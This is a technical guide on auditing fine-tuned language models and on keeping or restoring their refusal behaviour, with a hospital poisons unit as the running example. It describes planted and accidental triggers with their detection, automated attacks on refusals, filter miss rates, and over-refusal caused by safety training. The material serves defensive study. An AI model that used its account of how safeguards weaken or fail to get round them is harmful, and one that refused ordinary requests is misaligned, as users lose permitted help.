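An organisation that fine-tunes a closed model through a cloud service needs a different audit from one that downloads a medical model, because the first has the training data but not the weights, while the second has the weights but often lacks the data.

Comparing a model's weights or activations before and after adaptation can reveal changes that auditors didn't think to ask about. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), researchers gave original and fine-tuned models the same random web text and averaged the differences in their activations over the first five tokens. These differences pointed to the subject of the training data even though the text was unrelated to it. An AI agent with these clues was more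 than 30 times better at identifying specific details of the training than agents that could only question the models.

The 33 fine-tuned models in that experiment had very uniform training data, and mixing in ordinary text mostly removed the traces, so finding nothing in a model trained on varied hospital records would be weak reassurance. *Diff Mining* (2026) makes a similar comparison using the probabilities that two models give to possible next tokens, so it may suit an auditor who can see those probabilities but not the weights. Both methods can flag an unexpected subject, such as one brand of drug in a model that should not favour any brand. The auditor still has to test how the model behaves on that subject.

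Training records let an auditor look for causes directly. In the motor-claims example, the records would show that every file ended in a payment. But records can lead to false alarms. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025), an AI auditor gave a harmless protein dataset a high risk score because it mistook the contents for false medical information.

### Rare and triggered failures

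Suppose the adapted model refuses all 300 harmful prompts. A model that failed on 1% of such requests would still pass this test about one time in 20, because 0.99 to the power of 300 is about 0.05. Over 5,000 similar requests, that model would give about 50 harmful answers. The calculation assumes that real requests resemble the test prompts, which is doubtful for a list the unit wrote in an afternoon.

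Testers who can see token probabilities can look for rare failures without waiting for them to happen. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) recommends this access because sampling outputs can't efficiently cover the enormous range of possible inputs. For example, the chance that a model begins its answer by complying might rise from one in a million to one in 500 after fine-tuning. A test of 300 answers would probably miss the change, but a tester could see it in the token probabilities.

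For agents, Lin, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Principled Framework for Agent Safety Measurement*, search the possible sequences of actions instead of sampling a few. They discard the least likely sequences and calculate a safety score:

safety score = probability of the safe sequences / probability of all the sequences kept

One study tested a search for unsafe actions on four models and 72 tasks. On the tasks where all four had acted safely at temperature zero, Llama-3.1-70B's average score was only 0.88, so the search had found unsafe actions that the standard test missed. The score isn't a failure rate for real use, because the search favours branches that look unsafe and stops after ten minutes. The score also depends on a judge. The search took only two to six minutes per task on average, which seems acceptable for testing an agent that can make payments or delete records.

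Some failures happen only when the input contains a particular trigger, so prompts that lack the trigger will never expose them, however often they are repeated. Tampering can put a trigger into a model, but ordinary data could plausibly create one too. Suppose every training example containing the phrase "ward round" came from one senior toxicologist, whose colleagues always answered in full without asking why. The model might learn to treat the phrase as permission to answer, and a test set without the phrase would not reveal the problem.

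Access to the weights makes some planted triggers easier to detect. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) describes a method called Watch the Weights, which finds the directions in which fine-tuning changed each layer most and monitors activity along them. At best, it stopped 100% of triggered requests with a false alarm rate below 1%, but researchers had planted those triggers, and an accidental one may leave a weaker trace in the weights. The poisons unit can also search its training records for phrases that nearly always accompany one kind of answer, add those phrases to its harmful test prompts, and run both models again.

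## Preserving safety behaviour during fine-tuning

Suppose the poisons unit found that a system prompt was not enough and has to fine-tune its assistant. It can protect the refusals it must keep under its target policy by changing the training data, either adding safety examples or leaving out risky ones. It can also change the training procedure so that each update does less damage to those refusals. A customer of a hosted service can usually change only the data, because the provider runs the training and offers few settings.

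### Mixing in safety examples

The simplest method is to mix harmful requests, paired with safe answers, into the task data. The loss formula stays the same, but the loss on these added examples rises if the model becomes less likely to refuse.

In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) added between 100 and 2,000 safety examples to 20,000 general instructions from Alpaca and fine-tuned pretrained models on the mixture. A few hundred examples, about 3% of the data, made the answers much less harmful, and scores on standard benchmarks barely changed. But the model trained on 2,000 safety examples was overcautious on more than half of 50 harmless test prompts that sounded dangerous, such as questions about killing weeds.

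Those models had no safety training to lose, and protecting a released assistant proved harder. In the 2023 experiments with GPT-3.5 Turbo, researchers mixed safety examples from the same collection into Alpaca. After training, the harmfulness rate was 31.8% with no safety examples, 19.7% with 500 and 22.1% with 1,000, all far above the original model's 5.5%. The researchers note that OpenAI had used RLHF to make the original model safe, and a few hundred demonstrations may not replace that. The safety examples also made up only about 1% to 2% of the data.

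Developers rarely publish their own safety data, which would be the natural data to mix in, so *GR-SAP* (Fang, Zhou and Chen, 2026) uses the starting model to write a substitute. The model generates risky requests on chosen safety topics and answers them. The researchers filter out duplicate, garbled and off-topic requests, and revise any answer that a guard model flags as unsafe. These examples make up a tenth of the training data.

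They fine-tuned four models on five tasks, from school mathematics to medical exam questions, and ran each experiment three times. The table shows the average share of unsafe answers after fine-tuning. BeaverTails is a public safety dataset they used for comparison.

| Starting model | Task data only | With BeaverTails | With self-written examples | Largest fall in accuracy on any task with self-written examples |
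|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 1.0% | 14.0% | 0.5% | 0.9 points |
| Llama 3 8B | 6.3% | 31.6% | 0.6% | 0.7 points |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 16.4% | 42.2% | 10.7% | 1.8 points |
| Mistral 7B | 45.5% | 43.4% | 13.7% | 9.3 points |

Adding BeaverTails to the fine-tuning data made three of the four models much less safe than adding nothing. Fang and colleagues attribute this to poor-quality examples in public data, so anyone adapting a model should read a sample of the answers in a public dataset before using it.

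The self-written examples worked better, but nearly all of the improvement came from revising the unsafe answers. Unedited, the examples left Llama 3 at 5.9%, hardly better than with no safety data. The method is therefore partly a new round of safety training, not just a reminder of what the model already knew. The main tests covered harmful answers and task accuracy but not over-refusal, the obvious risk of such training. The poisons unit could reduce that risk by adding legitimate requests that resemble the harmful ones, as the Multiverse Computing researchers did for politics.

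Increasing the share of safety examples can also make a model less safe. After training on mathematics, Llama 3 gave unsafe answers to 0.9% of the requests in one test set when safety examples made up 10% of the training data, and to 8.1% when they made up 30%. Fang and colleagues suspect that the extra data added noise. Another possibility is that there were too few revised answers, since they typically made up less than 10% of the generated examples.

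*Every Sample Counts* (2026) addresses over-refusal. It treats refusing unsafe prompts and answering safe ones as constraints that training has to satisfy, instead of adding them to a summed training objective that may not balance them well. But satisfying a constraint on the training prompts doesn't guarantee the same behaviour on new ones. In early experiments the constraints generalised poorly from one safety dataset, so the researchers switched to a larger one.

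### Wording and prompt templates

Safety examples work best when they resemble the requests the model will receive. Bianchi and colleagues wrote the same safety data both as questions ("How do I break into a house?") and as instructions ("Write a step-by-step guide to breaking into a house"). Models trained on the questions complied with harmful instructions more often than those trained on the instructions. An even mix of the two formats did about as well as instructions alone, so a developer who doesn't know how users will phrase their requests can include both.

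The fixed text around a request also affects how well safety behaviour survives fine-tuning. Lyu and colleagues proposed in 2024 leaving safety instructions out of the prompt during fine-tuning and restoring them when the model is deployed, to avoid teaching the model to answer everything even when those instructions are present. This is easy to try and works with hosted services. However, the deployed model then gets a prompt it wasn't trained on, which could make its task answers worse. The poisons unit should therefore test models fine-tuned with and without the safety instructions, on the exact prompt its toxicologists will use.

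### Safety examples from the right domain

General safety examples may not prevent a failure specific to the domain. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, fine-tuned four open models on 1,000 examples of good advice about keeping and sharing research data. The models then recommended the same openness for private data, such as the records of a mobile app's users. The share of bad privacy answers rose from 0.2–2.4% to 11.9–31.2%, depending on the model, while scores on broad safety tests hardly changed.

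Mixing in general safety examples did not reliably help, even with 4,000 of them. But just 50 examples of good answers to the privacy questions returned the rate to roughly its original level. Putting suitable examples in the prompt also nearly eliminated the problem, without retraining.

However, somebody has to guess which situations the model will confuse. A hospital that trains on research protocols could probably foresee trouble with patients' records, but perhaps not the kind of problem Bakman and colleagues found with the Dolly dataset. They picked out 391 harmless examples that involve choosing between options, such as which vehicle to avoid if you don't want a flat tyre. Models trained on these did worse on questions about which job applicants to avoid than models trained on 391 random Dolly examples.

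### Leaving out risky examples

Instead of adding safety examples, a modifier can remove the task examples most likely to weaken refusal. In the work on risk scoring mentioned earlier, Wang, Zhang and colleagues first train one copy of the model on harmful data and another on safety data. The weight changes from these runs give a danger direction, d, and a safety direction, a. For each candidate example, they calculate the update that one training step on it would cause, and scale it to length 1 in each weight matrix. Calling that scaled update u, the score is

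risk = Σ (u·d − u·a)

where the sum runs over the weight matrices. A high score means that the example pushes the weights more towards the harmful copy than towards the safe one.

To test the scores, they ranked Dolly's examples by score and trained Qwen3-8B separately on groups of 1,000 from different parts of the ranking. The model gave unsafe answers to 71.3% of test requests after training on the riskiest group and 2.6% after training on the safest, and the rates for the groups in between followed the expected order. Scores from this model also ranked the data correctly for the 32-billion-parameter version, whose rates ranged from 28.9% to 2.0%. A modifier could therefore score the data on a small model before training a large one.

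Scoring each example with an existing safety reward model separated the riskiest and safest groups nearly as well as the new method did, by an average of 43.8 percentage points against 49.9 across the models and datasets. It usually put the middle groups in the wrong order, but it may be good enough for a team that only wants to drop the worst examples.

The main experiments measured safety but not how well the models learned a task. That matters for the poisons unit because its answers about lethal doses, which are the reason for fine-tuning, might well get some of the highest risk scores.

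*Follow the Gradient* (2026) removes the 20% of examples in Tulu 3, a large public instruction-tuning dataset, whose gradients most resemble those of unsafe answers. Training on the rest reduced the success of an automated attack on refusals by up to 22% and largely preserved or improved the models' capabilities. The removed examples included failed tool calls and arithmetic word problems, which a content filter would be unlikely to flag.

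### Choosing data within a drift budget

*SAFE-DRIFT* lets the modifier set a limit on unwanted change. It needs a large pool of candidate examples, a small set that represents the task, and reference prompts on which the model's behaviour should stay the same. If g is the gradient of the task loss and F is the Fisher matrix for the reference prompts, the ideal weight change Δθ

maximises −g·Δθ, subject to ½ Δθᵀ F Δθ ≤ ρ and ‖Δθ‖ ≤ ε

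Here ρ is the drift budget and ε limits the size of the whole update. When both limits constrain the update, the solution points along −(F + αI)⁻¹g, with α chosen so that the update uses the whole drift budget. This divides the gradient's component in each sensitive direction by that direction's sensitivity plus α. If α is 1, a component in a direction of sensitivity 99 shrinks a hundredfold, while one in a direction of zero sensitivity stays the same. The whole update is then rescaled to length ε. A search picks the examples whose combined gradients come closest to this update, and ordinary fine-tuning on those examples follows.

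The Fisher penalty, ½ Δθᵀ F Δθ, again approximates a KL divergence, this time on the reference prompts. The average probability of any unwanted kind of answer on those prompts can rise by at most √(KL/2), so a divergence of 0.02 allows a rise of at most ten percentage points.

The approximation tracked the measured KL divergence fairly well. When the researchers varied the budget, the rank correlation between the two was 0.97 in a medical experiment and 0.67 in one on emotional-support conversations. In coding experiments on models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters, training on 15% of the pool, chosen this way, reduced the measured divergence by 31% to 60% compared with training on all of it. With a 7-billion-parameter model, this selection also improved coding performance more than mixing in reference examples did, and caused less drift.

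Preserving the reference behaviour reduced the gain in task accuracy more in medicine. Accuracy on medical exam questions rose by 1.5 points with the selected examples, compared with 3.3 for randomly chosen ones, while the TruthfulQA score fell by 3.8 points instead of 6.9. About 77% of the candidate examples helped the task partly through directions that also affected the reference behaviour, which left few ways to improve accuracy without harming that behaviour. A hospital would have to decide whether keeping about three points of truthfulness is worth giving up about two points of exam accuracy.

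None of these experiments measured refusal. The reference prompts covered bias, truthfulness, mathematics and general knowledge. The poisons unit could use harmful requests as its reference prompts without changing the method, but that use is untested, and the method would protect only the behaviour those prompts represent.

### Penalising distance from the starting model

A modifier who controls the training code can keep all the data and change the loss instead. The usual choice is a KL penalty:

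loss = task loss + λ × KL(starting model ‖ model in training)

A larger λ holds the model closer to its starting point. Suppose the starting model refuses a dangerous request 99% of the time and the model in training refuses it 60% of the time. If refusing and complying are the only possible answers, the divergence is 0.99 × ln(0.99/0.60) + 0.01 × ln(0.01/0.40), or about 0.46. The penalty discourages this drop in refusals, but only if the software calculates it on that request. A penalty calculated only on handover notes will protect refusals indirectly at best.

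The method also takes extra time, since the starting model has to process the same text. With LoRA it needs little extra memory, because switching the adapter off gives the starting model's probabilities. In SAFE-DRIFT's comparison, adding a KL penalty to other data-selection methods reduced drift but generally lowered task accuracy.

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, try to lessen that drawback by penalising changes to only 50 tokens. They choose the tokens that had gained the most probability from safety training in answers to harmful questions. These include "cannot" but also everyday words such as "or" and "can". Most of their experiments deliberately mix harmful examples into the training data. In those experiments, their method, PACT, preserved refusals much better than a penalty on the whole vocabulary.

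The evidence for PACT is thin when the fine-tuning data is harmless. Ordinary fine-tuning of Qwen2.5-7B to sort news articles by topic raised the rate of unsafe answers on HarmBench only from 7% to 8%, so there was little safety loss to prevent. PACT lowered the rate to 6%, a difference of a few answers, but classification accuracy was 88.6% instead of 90.9%.

### Limiting changes to the first words

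The experiment by Qi and colleagues that protected the first five tokens used a loss that weakens the training signal as a token's probability moves away from its starting value. Relative to ordinary training, the gradient for the token at position t has the weight

w = 2σ(β × (log p_start − log p_new))

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β sets the strength of the limit. At the start of training the two probabilities are equal and w is 1. Suppose training has raised the probability of a token from 0.05 to 0.5. With β at 2, the value for the second to fifth tokens, w has fallen to 0.02, and training almost stops pushing that token further. With β at 0.1, the value for later tokens, w is still 0.89. (The first token had a β of 0.5.)

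This method needs the starting model but no safety data. It largely prevented the loss of refusal on the chat summaries and database queries, while lowering Llama-2-7b-Chat's task scores by 1.6 and 0.6 points respectively. The trade-off was worse on school mathematics, where the limit reduced the harmfulness rate from 3.3% to 2.0% but also reduced accuracy from 41.7% to 37.4%. Another model, Gemma-1.1-7B, lost no accuracy on mathematics. Raising the learning rate gradually worked nearly as well on the summaries and queries, so it makes sense to try that first.

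Qi and colleagues also tried strengthening refusal before any customer training. They wrote 256 examples in which an answer starts to help with a harmful request and then breaks off to refuse, and trained the model on these together with its own answers to ordinary requests. Fine-tuning on harmless data then did less damage to the model's safety behaviour. General quality fell only slightly, with the model's answers winning 49.5% of comparisons with an older model's, down from 51.8%.

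### Removing the part of an update that conflicts with safety

Another approach compares the task's gradient with a safety gradient at each step. Let g be the gradient of the task loss and s the gradient of a safety loss, calculated on harmful requests paired with refusals. Training moves the weights against g. If g·s is negative, that step increases the safety loss, so the software replaces g with

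g′ = g − (g·s / s·s) s

For example, take g = (3, 1) and s = (−1, 1). Then g·s is −2 and s·s is 2, so g′ = (3, 1) + (−1, 1) = (2, 2). With a step size of 0.1, the original update would lower the task loss by about 1.0 and raise the safety loss by about 0.2. The corrected update would lower the task loss by about 0.8, a fifth less, and to a first approximation would leave the safety loss unchanged.

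*NeuronGuard* (2026) reports that the two gradients conflict in a large fraction of steps. It trains on both losses and randomly chooses which gradient to correct, so that the same goal isn't compromised every time. A step can still raise the safety loss under this rule. If the software corrects s in the example instead of g, s becomes (−0.4, 1.2). Adding g gives (2.6, 2.2), and a step against that vector raises the safety loss slightly. A modifier with a firm limit on lost refusals might prefer to always correct the task's gradient and accept slower learning.

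### The objection from curvature

The projection relies on slopes, which describe a loss accurately only over very small steps. In the two-weight model that illustrated the curvature theory, a check before training would find no conflict, but training soon moves y, the weight that controls refusal.

Recalculating both gradients at every step largely answers the objection in that model. The damage there is 50y², so the safety gradient is (0, 100y). With a step size of 0.1, y stays at zero for one update and reaches 0.001 on the next. From then on the gradients conflict, and the projection removes the task gradient's entire y component. The damage therefore stays at 0.00005, whereas without the projection it would be about 9.5 after 30 updates.

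In practice, the software estimates the safety gradient from a small batch of requests, so it can miss damage to behaviour that the batch doesn't cover. Large updates can also overshoot before the next check, so small early steps should help projection as well as ordinary training. SAFE-DRIFT accounts for curvature in the reference behaviour, but it treats the whole training run as one step from the starting weights. It calls this reasonable for supervised fine-tuning but warns that it may fail for reinforcement training, where updates can grow large.

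### Adapting the same model repeatedly

Organisations usually train a model more than once. The poisons unit might train its model on new antidote guidance in spring and a new report format in autumn, each time starting from the previous version.

*SafeAnchor* (2026) tests Llama-2-7B-Chat over three successive adaptations to different domains. With ordinary LoRA, the model's safety score fell from 91.4 to 78.3, then 61.5, then 43.6, a larger drop each time. SafeGrad, an earlier method that projects away conflicting gradients, slowed the decline but still finished at 67.4. SafeAnchor, which tries to preserve the weight directions that matter most for safety throughout, finished at 85.2, and its performance in the new domains was within 1.3 points of ordinary LoRA's. SafeAnchor's safety lead over SafeGrad grew from 17.8 points on plain requests to 23.8 under an automated attack.

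The small loss is surprising, given the evidence from Ponkshe and colleagues that safety and general learning share the same weight directions. The two teams may have identified different directions, but results from one old 7-billion-parameter model aren't enough to tell. SafeGrad's steady decline suggests that a method can look adequate after one adaptation and prove inadequate after three.

Testing each new version only against the previous one would miss a gradual decline in refusals. If the poisons unit retrains every month and allows the refusal rate to fall by one point per release, the rate could fall twelve points in a year even though every release passed. The unit should compare every version with the original starting model and apply the one-point limit to the total loss. If a version exceeds the limit, the unit can retrain the starting model on all the accumulated task data,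 which avoids building on the earlier losses. That longer run needs the same protection and testing.

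## Restoring safety behaviour after fine-tuning

Suppose the poisons unit trained its model without these protections, and tests show that it now refuses fewer harmful requests than the starting model did. The unit could train the model again, or it could repair the finished model, sometimes within seconds. An organisation that downloads a model fine-tuned by someone else may only be able to repair it, because it lacks the training data. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) calls this a supply-chain risk, since organisations can reuse models from public hubs without repeating the original safety training.

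### Adding a safety vector

The simplest repair adds the effect of safety training back to the weights:

θ′ = θ_tuned + α(θ_aligned − θ_base)

Here θ_tuned is the fine-tuned model, θ_aligned is a model with safety training, and θ_base is the same model without it. The difference in brackets is a task vector for safety, and α sets how much of it to add. Suppose one weight is 0.30 without safety training, 0.40 with it, and 0.37 after the customer's fine-tuning. Setting α to 0.2 moves the weight to 0.39, while setting it to 1 moves the weight to 0.47, well past its value in the aligned model.

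*Language Models are Homer Simpson!* (Bhardwaj, Anh and Poria, 2024) introduces RESTA, which takes the difference in weights between Llama-2-7B-Chat and a copy whose refusals were deliberately weakened, and adds half of it to the fine-tuned model. Subtracting the pretrained model from the chat model instead would mix helpfulness with safety, because the chat model learned both. Across models trained on code, mathematics and general instructions in three languages, RESTA reduced harmful answers from 18.6% to 5.1% after LoRA training and from 9.2% to 1.5% after full fine-tuning.

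Seth and colleagues took a third approach in their SafeTune library. They gave the starting model extra safety training on public preference data and used the resulting change as the vector. This vector reflects safety training the starting model never had, so adding it can raise refusal above the original level.

### SafeLoRA

SafeLoRA edits the customer's update instead of adding a second one. For each layer, Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, calculate V = W_aligned − W_unaligned, normally from the developer's chat and pretrained models. They then pass the LoRA update ΔW through the matrix

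C = VVᵀ / ‖V‖

where ‖V‖ is the square root of the sum of V's squared entries. If CΔW points in nearly the same direction as ΔW, the layer keeps its update. If the cosine similarity between them falls below a threshold, CΔW replaces ΔW.

For example, in a layer with only two output directions, where the developer's training changed the weights by 0.6 and 0.1, C multiplies the customer's update by about 0.59 in the first direction and 0.02 in the second. An update equally large in both directions has a similarity of 0.73 to its edited version, so SafeLoRA would replace it at a threshold of 0.75 but not at 0.7. SafeLoRA therefore favours the directions that the developer's training changed most, on the assumption that they represent safety. Ponkshe and colleagues found that such directions matter for learning in general, which is a reason to expect some loss of task performance.

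In Hsu and colleagues' own test, Llama-2-7B-Chat failed to refuse 86.7% of harmful requests after training on Alpaca. SafeLoRA reduced this to 6.7%, and the model's general quality score improved. Llama-3-8B-Instruct had less room to improve, since it failed to refuse only 7.3% of harmful requests after training on harmless chat summaries. SafeLoRA reduced this to 7.0%, while the model's summary score fell from 49.0% to 47.6%.

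Vishnubhotla and colleagues tested SafeLoRA independently on their four models. The table shows the results after training on science questions.

| Model | Harmful answers, LoRA | Harmful answers, SafeLoRA | Accuracy, LoRA | Accuracy, SafeLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10.8% | 6.0% | 55.4% | 46.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.6% | 3.3% | 74.1% | 67.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 14.2% | 8.3% | 75.3% | 76.8% |
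| Qwen3-8B | 5.7% | 6.6% | 77.7% | 67.8% |

The researchers compared the most accurate LoRA version of each model with the safest SafeLoRA version, which should favour SafeLoRA on safety. But Qwen3-8B gave harmful answers slightly more often with SafeLoRA, and its accuracy was ten points lower. The increase was about 16 harmful answers out of 1,840, so it could be due to chance. The most accurate SafeLoRA version of the same model, however, gave harmful answers 9.7% of the time, which is harder to attribute to chance.

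The trade-off was much better on school mathematics, where one SafeLoRA version of Llama-3.1-8B cut harmful answers from 6.9% to 3.2% and lost less than a percentage point of accuracy. A team considering SafeLoRA therefore has to test it on its own model and task.

### Merging layer by layer

Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025), in *SafeMERGE*, use the same similarity test to find suspect layers but repair them differently. They train a separate LoRA adapter on 100 to 2,500 safety examples and blend it into the layers that fail:

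ΔW_merged = αΔW_tuned + (1 − α)ΔW_safe

With α at 0.7, a suspect layer keeps 70% of the customer's update and takes 30% of the safety adapter's. The other layers stay as they are. The safety adapter doesn't depend on the task, so an organisation can train it once and reuse it whenever it fine-tunes the same starting model.

Djuhera and colleagues compared several methods for restoring safety in Llama-3.1-8B after training on biomedical questions. Training had raised the rate of harmful answers on one test set from 11.3% to 23.5%. SafeLoRA reduced it to 16.7%, RESTA to 10.3% and SafeMERGE to 9.1%. Training had also raised task accuracy from 74.4% to 78.8%. SafeMERGE kept all of that gain, while RESTA lost most of it, ending at 75.7%. SafeMERGE also had the best overall balance of safety and accuracy on the other three models in the main tests. These results come from SafeMERGE's own developers.

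### Repairing the clinical assistant

Seth and colleagues tried three of these repairs on their clinical assistant, the small Llama model trained on 8,000 conversations between patients and doctors. They calibrated each repair's strength separately.

| Version | HarmBench refusal | AdvBench refusal | Medical exam accuracy | Repair time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 87.0% | 96.0% | 52.5% | – |
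| After fine-tuning | 57.5% | 81.5% | 50.6% | – |
| Task arithmetic, α = 0.2 | 72.0% | 86.5% | 50.0% | 2.9 seconds |
| RESTA, α = 0.3 | 60.0% | 76.5% | 46.5% | 16.6 seconds |
| SafeMerge, threshold 0.95 | 72.0% | 92.0% | 53.1% | 4.3 seconds |

Task arithmetic, the basic version of adding a safety vector, recovered about half of the HarmBench refusals lost in training and lowered exam accuracy by 0.6 points. SafeMerge, the library's implementation of SafeMERGE, recovered the same share on HarmBench, did better than task arithmetic on AdvBench, and slightly improved exam accuracy. RESTA hardly helped on HarmBench and worsened both the AdvBench score and exam accuracy.

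After either of the two better repairs, the assistant still failed to refuse 28% of the HarmBench requests, compared with 13% for the starting model. A hospital that required the original level of refusal would have to reject both repairs.

In a separate run, Seth and colleagues applied the task-arithmetic patch at full strength. Refusal fell to 13.5% and exam accuracy to 20.7%. Guessing on the four-option exam questions would score about 25%, so the model had evidently stopped working. Adding more of a safety vector can therefore make a model less safe, and the formula doesn't show where that begins. Applying the patch takes seconds, so a team can try several values of α. It should choose between them on one set of prompts and report the final result on another, because the best of several scores on a single set is likely to overstate performance.

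The average also does not show how results differed between requests. The repaired assistant directly refused the question about taking controlled drugs, instead of repeating a stock sentence. It also clearly refused to help forge a prescription, a request it had previously deflected. But it did not improve on every one of the 18 test questions.

### Strengthening the refusal direction

Chhabra and colleagues developed a repair called SPECTRA, which strengthens refusal without training the model. They first run the starting model on harmful and harmless prompts and take the difference between the average activations on each set to get a refusal direction, r. They confirm that r influences refusal by checking that removing it suppresses refusals and adding it causes them.

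They then run harmful prompts through the fine-tuned model. For a weight matrix W, they find the output directions that are most active on these prompts and keep only the part of W that writes to them, which they call W̃. The repair is

W′ = W + α r rᵀ W̃

The product rᵀW̃ measures how strongly an input already activates the refusal direction through this part of the matrix. Multiplying by r adds a proportional amount in the same direction. Suppose α is 0.07, r has length 1, and the measured activation is 5 for a harmful request and 0.2 for a harmless one. The repair then adds 0.35 to the first and 0.014 to the second. Because the repair amplifies an existing signal, it would do little if fine-tuning had erased that signal. In the medical Llama that the researchers examined, about a quarter of the signal was missing.

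The table shows the share of harmful requests that succeeded before and after the repair. The field tests use requests from the model's domain, and the automated attack searches for text that gets past refusals.

| Model | Field tests | Automated attack |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, medical | 28.8% → 11.6% | 31% → 6% |
| Llama-2-7B, legal | 17.0% → 6.5% | 66% → 43% |
| Llama-2-7B, financial | 8.5% → 7.1% | 62% → 47% |
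| Gemma-2-9B, medical | 20.0% → 5.4% | 36% → 0% |
| Gemma-2-9B, financial | 71.8% → 7.0% | 66% → 1% |

SPECTRA improved results on the field tests without any medical, legal or financial safety data, which makes it attractive to an organisation that has none. But the three Llama models already refused all 100 ordinary harmful requests, so their results don't show that SPECTRA can restore a model's refusal of such requests. The financial Gemma model is better evidence, because the share of ordinary harmful requests it failed to refuse fell from 21% to zero.

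Both medical models scored the same on medical exams after the repair as before it, but the financial Gemma fell from 91% to 86% on a general reading test. Chhabra and colleagues had to tune the settings for each model, so a team cannot apply SPECTRA without testing it.

### Unlearning

Unlearning trains a finished model to stop giving particular answers. In negative preference optimisation (NPO), the team supplies a "forget" set of harmful requests with the unwanted answers, and a second set of examples representing the abilities to keep. Training lowers the probability of the unwanted answers relative to where it started, and its effect on them weakens as that probability falls. Reversing ordinary training doesn't weaken in this way and can badly damage the model.

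NPO needs training hardware, possibly hours of computing, and someone who can write down the harms in advance. It may also suppress a behaviour without erasing it. Seth and colleagues cite experiments in which light fine-tuning brought back hazardous behaviour after unlearning. If the poisons unit fine-tunes its model again after using NPO, it should retest for the harmful behaviour that NPO targeted.

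### SafeTune's comparison

Seth and colleagues compared a safety vector, NPO and SafeGrad on the same tests. SafeGrad works during training, so using it means rerunning the fine-tuning from the starting model instead of repairing the fine-tuned one. The table shows average refusal rates on their seven sets of harmful requests.

| Model and training data | Starting model | After fine-tuning | Safety vector | SafeGrad | NPO |
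|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 80.3% | 77.5% | 96.7% | 93.7% | 93.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, legal | 80.3% | 51.9% | 72.8% | 93.6% | 82.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, code | 80.3% | 51.1% | 71.1% | 95.0% | 98.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, code | 78.1% | 13.6% | 68.0% | 89.0% | 99.1% |

The safety vector was enough when the model had lost little of its refusal behaviour, but it fell short of the starting model in the other three cases. It is still a sensible first step for a team with suitable reference models, because it takes almost no effort to try.

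Some methods did not transfer between model families. Seven methods that act during training, including LISA, TAR and AsFT, barely beat ordinary fine-tuning, with refusal rates of 22% or less. The three best weight repairs gave nearly identical results across eight combinations of model and data. Seth and colleagues ran each experiment once, so they don't rank methods with similar scores.

*Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* (2026) found a similar problem in four models trained for step-by-step reasoning. The paper's method, SafeReAct, made all four safer, while an established method called circuit breaker did so for only one.

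A repair with a good average score on harmful requests can also damage the model's other abilities. SCRUB, another repair in the SafeTune library, reduced one model's score on school mathematics to zero, which testing only refusal would not have revealed.

### When a repair causes too much refusal

Nine of the 12 repaired models in SafeTune's comparison refused more than their starting models did. Some of that increase may be over-refusal, but the comparison doesn't include the over-refusal rates needed to tell.

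Chhabra and colleagues measured how often models refused 1,000 harmless Alpaca requests after several repairs. SafeMERGE raised the refusal rate by 11 to 19 percentage points, depending on the model, while SPECTRA changed it by between −0.8 and 1.3 points. SafeMERGE's good accuracy scores don't rule out such a problem, because mathematics and biomedical exam questions are unlikely to trigger refusals. However, Chhabra and colleagues were testing their own method against competitors, and most Alpaca requests don't resemble dangerous ones. SPECTRA might do worse on harmless requests that do, such as a toxicologist's question about a lethal dose.

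The poisons unit fine-tuned its model partly so that it would answer legitimate dose questions. Adding a general safety vector may restore the refusals that the unit meant to remove along with those lost by accident, because the vector can't separate the two. After any repair, the unit therefore has to retest the model on legitimate dose questions as well as harmful requests.

### Steering activations

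Steering edits activations, not weights, so a team can switch it off at once or apply it only to some requests. However, steering too strongly damages useful answers, as it did in the later layers of the credit-risk assistant.

In *Beyond Token-Level Guidance*, Gan, Li and Luo (2026) steer a specialised model using a general model from a different family. In their code and mathematics tests, the specialised model writes the first 15 tokens of an answer, and the software checks whether its activations resemble those for unsafe answers. If they do, the software takes a safety direction from the general model, converts it to fit the specialised model's activations and adds it to them for the next 50 tokens. The specialised model then finishes the answer without steering. Setting up the conversion takes 100 prompts.

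This method improved safety modestly. A coding model produced insecure code in 14% of 351 tests instead of 18%, or about 14 fewer insecure answers. A mathematics model handled 96% of the XSTest prompts safely instead of 92%, and a medical model stayed at 99%. Steering changed task accuracy by at most about one percentage point, and answers took 1.3 times as long.

Gan and colleagues also show why they don't let the general model influence the choice of tokens directly. When Qwen3-8B guided a mathematics model this way, accuracy fell from 79.0% to 27.7%. The mathematics model often reached the right answer, but Qwen's influence made it keep writing, and the scoring program then scored a later number instead.

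*HyperSafe* (2026) reports much larger gains from another method that works while the model answers. LoRA training had raised average rates of harmful answers from 1–5% to 19–31%. The method adds a network 3–4% the size of the original model, which has 7 or 8 billion parameters. It brought the rate of harmful answers below 1% on all 12 test sets and kept task accuracy within one point.

### Filters on inputs and outputs

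Filters can check a request before it reaches the main model, or an answer before it reaches the user. They are often the only fix available to a customer of a closed model. For an agent, filters also have to check tool calls.

*HyperSafe* also tested Llama Guard 4, a 12-billion-parameter filter model from Meta. The filter missed 6.5% of the harmful prompts in AdvBench and 53.6% of those in BeaverTails. Some BeaverTails prompts are fairly innocuous, which may explain part of the higher miss rate, but a filter can clearly do well on one list and badly on another.

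Filters are most useful as a second layer. The clinical assistant repaired with SafeMerge still failed to refuse 8% of AdvBench requests. If a filter missed 6.5% of those at random, about 0.5% of all the requests would get past both the model and the filter. The true figure would probably be higher, because an oddly worded request that gets past the model may well get past the filter too.

A general filter may also block the toxicologists' dose questions, even if the model can answer them well. The poisons unit would need a filter it can adjust to its own policy, and should test whether changing the policy changes the filter's decisions.

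### Which repairs are available

The choice depends first on what the organisation can access.

| Repair | What it needs | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety vector | The tuned weights and two matching reference models | Anyone with the weights of a suitable open model |
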